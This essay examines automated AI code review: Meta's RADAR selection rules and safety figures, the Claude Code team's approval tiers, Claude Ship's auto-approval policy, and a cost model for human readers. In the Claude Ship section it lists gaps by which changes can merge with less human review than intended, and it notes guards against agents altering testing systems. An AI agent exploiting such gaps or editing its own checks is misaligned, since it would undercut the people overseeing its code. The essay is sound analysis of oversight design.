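After an incident, every change of the same kind should go back to a human reader until the team understands the cause. People should also read a random sample of the changes that merged without human review, because a silent fault would otherwise never trigger a return to human review. A serious defect in the sample should count as an incident even if it has not hurt anyone yet.

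### How Meta's RADAR selects changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Meta built it because its reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the amount of code in each change that people merged roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

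RADAR's rules depend on where a change comes from:

| Source | What the source must show | Risk score needed | Does a model read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rewriting rule | Someone has approved the program | None | No |
| Program that uses a language model for bulk edits | Someone has vetted its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| AI agent following a runbook (stored instructions for one kind of task) | A clean record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
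| Person | A suitable role and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% | Yes |

These thresholds are typical, but each part of Meta can set its own. One part effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the model's review.

A clean record means no production incidents (failures in live systems), few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. The minimum matters because even a runbook that has merged 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident, 600 in total, could still have a true incident rate as high as 0.5%. Meta's daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents, and excludes any with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents do not alter the testing system without oversight.

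An automated change that meets these conditions then goes through four stages:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews.
2. A machine learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident.
3. A language model reads the code. It has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting, added logging or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a large structural change sends it to a person.
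4. The approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

When a person writes a change that passes the checks, they can merge it at once and have a colleague read the code afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, the colleague may not need to read it.

The safe categories are probably the weakest part of this design, because the model has to recognise them correctly. "Refactoring without behavioural change" is safe only if behaviour really stays the same, and a reviewer that misses a fault will also miss the resulting change in behaviour. A team can check this more dependably by comparing the outputs of the old and new code.

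### What RADAR's safety record shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At Meta, RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

It would be a mistake to conclude that automated review is 50 times safer than human review. RADAR handles changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged 10% then contains 60% of the incident-causing changes, and the other 90% contains 40%. The ratio between the two incident rates is:

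(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

So the unflagged changes are already about 13 times safer than the flagged ones, whoever reviews them. RADAR usually draws the line further down, at the safest half or less. Adams and colleagues do not report how many incident-causing changes fall in that half, but the possible effect is large:

| Riskier group | Share of incident-causing changes in it | How many times safer the other changes are |
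|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 60% (Meta's example) | 13.5 |
| Riskiest 50% | 90% (assumed) | 9 |
| Riskiest 50% | 95% (assumed) | 19 |
| Riskiest 50% | 98% (assumed) | 49 |

Sorting could therefore account for most or all of the fiftyfold difference. The table simplifies the real comparison. The changes outside RADAR include some low-risk ones, which would narrow the gap, while the exclusions and safe categories would widen it. Incidents also differ much more than reverts do, which is consistent with sorting because the score mainly predicts incidents.

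The revert and incident rates for RADAR also use all the changes it reviewed as the denominator, including those it did not merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 changes it merged, and the rates for other changes count only merged ones, RADAR's revert rate rises from a third of the rate for other changes to just over half, and its incident rate rises from 1/50 to about 1/31.

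Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that its rules changed during the rollout, but they conclude that relaxing the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did not reduce safety. The evidence is weak because they report one pair of safety figures for the whole period, not separate figures for before and after the change.

The RADAR paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. If the figure means that other changes took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

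More direct evidence comes from a footnote, which reports that experts examined every incident and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a human reviewer would not have caught them. If so, it is a good sign, although the experts knew the outcome and the number of incidents is not public.

A better test would send a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human readers as well, and count the serious defects they find. Incidents would be too rare to compare the two halves. If other changes cause one incident per 1,000 merges and RADAR's cause one per 50,000, RADAR's 331,720 merges would have produced only about seven incidents.

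The RADAR policy is meant to pick out changes that rarely cause harm, and it seems to do that well. But the results do not show that a model could replace human readers on the changes RADAR excludes, which include most of the ones that matter for safety.

### The Claude Code team's tiers

The Claude Code team's classifier can require zero, one or two human approvers, but changes to some files always need human approval. According to paddo, these files include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control testing and building, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Requiring human approval is especially sensible for the updater because it delivers fixes to users, so a fault in it could block its own fix.

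The team tracks human approvals and comments, and how long changes wait for them. Osmani, Lunt and Wang treat revert and incident rates as the guardrail. If either rate rises, the team has only moved human time from reviewing to repairing. According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test for its model reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions that does not raise its score.

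The share of merges that the team reverted fell by over 40% between June and September 2026 as merges more than doubled, but a higher proportion of trivial changes could produce the same result without any improvement in review. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 50, or 5%. It then merges 1,000 trivial changes as well and reverts 10 of them. The share falls to 60 in 2,000, or 3%, a 40% drop, although the original kind of change is as faulty as before. Publishing the revert rate for each tier would show whether this happened.

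A team can also repair a fault without a revert, by switching off a flag or merging a correction, and some reverts are only precautions. Revert rates are therefore much more useful for comparing similar changes within one team over time than for comparing Anthropic with Meta.

According to InfoQ, the team also says that the process still lacks one control. paddo criticises the process for using only Claude as a reviewer. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these found a serious bug. This evidence is rough because the 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request, and some bugs were introduced after Claude's review. Claude, rather than a person, also judged which findings were real. Even so, adding a second model costs little and is worth testing when no person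 will read a change.

### Automatic approval in Claude Ship

When Anthropic launched its Code Review service in March 2026, it described approval as "still a human call". In November it launched Claude Ship, which can approve changes itself under a policy the team keeps in its repository (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). In one of Anthropic's examples, a correction to misleading documentation merged the same evening, but a documentation reviewer had also signed off on it, so the example does not show approval by Claude alone.

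The policy sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* says that the strictest rule wins when several apply, and that the system reads the policy from the main version of the code. A pull request therefore cannot relax the rules for its own approval. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) adds that the command developers use to submit changes does not commit files that set rules, so a person has to commit them separately.

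Several settings can still let a change through with less review than the team intended:

- The approval check does not block a merge unless the team makes it a required check on GitHub.
- The author can count as one of the people. A rule that asks for one person may mean that nobody else looks, and a rule that asks for two may add only one independent reader.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
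- Allowing Claude to approve a change does not start a review. Unless the policy requires a passing review first, Claude can approve code that nothing has reviewed.
- The policy cannot take test results into account, so the tests need to be a separate required check.

A team can begin in observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends enforcing the policy once its decisions match those of the team's reviewers. Agreement is a weak test, because people also approve faulty code. In a better trial, people would carefully read 300 of the changes that the policy would have let through. If they found no serious defects, the rate of such defects would probably be below 1%, not counting any that the readers missed.

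### Why cheap reversal carries much of the case

Meta and the Claude Code team can both release a change gradually, watch for trouble and undo it quickly. This limits the loss from a defect that nobody caught:

loss = harm per hour × hours until repair + cost of repair + permanent harm

Being able to revert a change quickly is of little use against silent faults, because the damage accumulates until someone notices. If a fault in a web application costs $50 an hour and the team repairs it after 10 hours, the total cost is $500. If nobody notices the fault for 60 days, the total is $72,000, even if the repair takes one minute.

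The guardrail also depends on many merges. Suppose one merge in 1,000 normally causes an incident, and letting changes merge unread doubles that rate. Over 9,000 merges, the team would expect 18 incidents instead of 9. An alarm set at 15 incidents would detect the doubling about 79% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. Anthropic's main codebase reached 9,000 merges in less than a day in September, but a pump team that merges 20 changes a week would need almost nine years.

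The argument that faulty changes can be reversed mostly fails for implanted devices and aircraft. An implanted pump keeps running the faulty version until it receives an update, and an airline has to install corrected software on every affected aircraft. Neither fix undoes harm already done. Reading the code after it is in use, as Meta allows for some changes, therefore cannot replace reading it beforehand.

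Because merging a change does not release it, a pump team could let tidying changes merge unread during development and have people read everything that changed before the next release. This keeps faults away from patients, but reviewers then face a long list of changes, and people seem to find fewer issues in longer code. Someone should still read each change to the dosing routine separately. Unread merges make more sense for the company's website and internal tools, as long as nothing in the device or its tests depends on them.

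Long training runs fall in between. The team can return to a saved copy of the model from before the fault, so the loss is mostly the computing time since then. On a run that costs $5,000 a day, a fault present from the start wastes $5,000 if it is caught after one day and $300,000 if it is caught after 60. Automatic checks during the run can therefore reduce the loss more than a faster way to revert the code. Returning to a saved copy no longer fixes the problem once other people rely on the model or its output has been used to train another.

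### Three changes and their tiers

The value of a human reader depends on how likely a serious defect is to remain after the other checks (d), the share of such defects the reader would catch (c), and the loss if one escapes (L):

value of reading = d × c × L

The earlier estimate was that a person who reads independently catches about a third of what a model missed. A careful review of 37 minutes, the median in Tufano's experiment, costs about $62 at $100 an hour. The other figures here are assumptions, and the second reader's value assumes that they catch a third of what the first one missed:

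| Change | d | L | Value of first reader | Value of second reader | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the pump maker's website | 1% | $500 | $1.67 | $1.11 | No reader |
| Tidy the code that loads data for a 60-day training run | 0.1% | $300,000 | $100 | $67 | One reader |
| Change how an implanted pump resumes after a pause | 1% | $100,000 | $333 | $222 | Two readers |

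The spelling correction can merge after the automated checks, but not every text edit is low-risk. Changing "mcg" to "mg" on the pump's screen would need two readers, because someone might then enter 1,000 times the intended dose.

The low value of d for the data loader assumes that the team has run the old and new versions on the same files and confirmed that they produce identical batches. One person should read the change and that comparison before the run starts. A second reader would barely be worth the time, since people often miss the same things. Two readers would be justified if the run cost $100,000 a day, or if the change was meant to alter which data the model is trained on. Once the run has started, the change should wait for the next run unless it repairs a fault.

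The pump change needs two readers other than its author, and a test that resumes after a pause and continues for several cycles. The $100,000 is a low estimate for an injury, and a larger figure would strengthen the case for these readers. The team can use the calculation to justify adding readers, but should never use it to remove one that its rules or a safety standard require, because nobody can estimate a 1% chance of a missed defect precisely enough to rely on it for a patient's safety.
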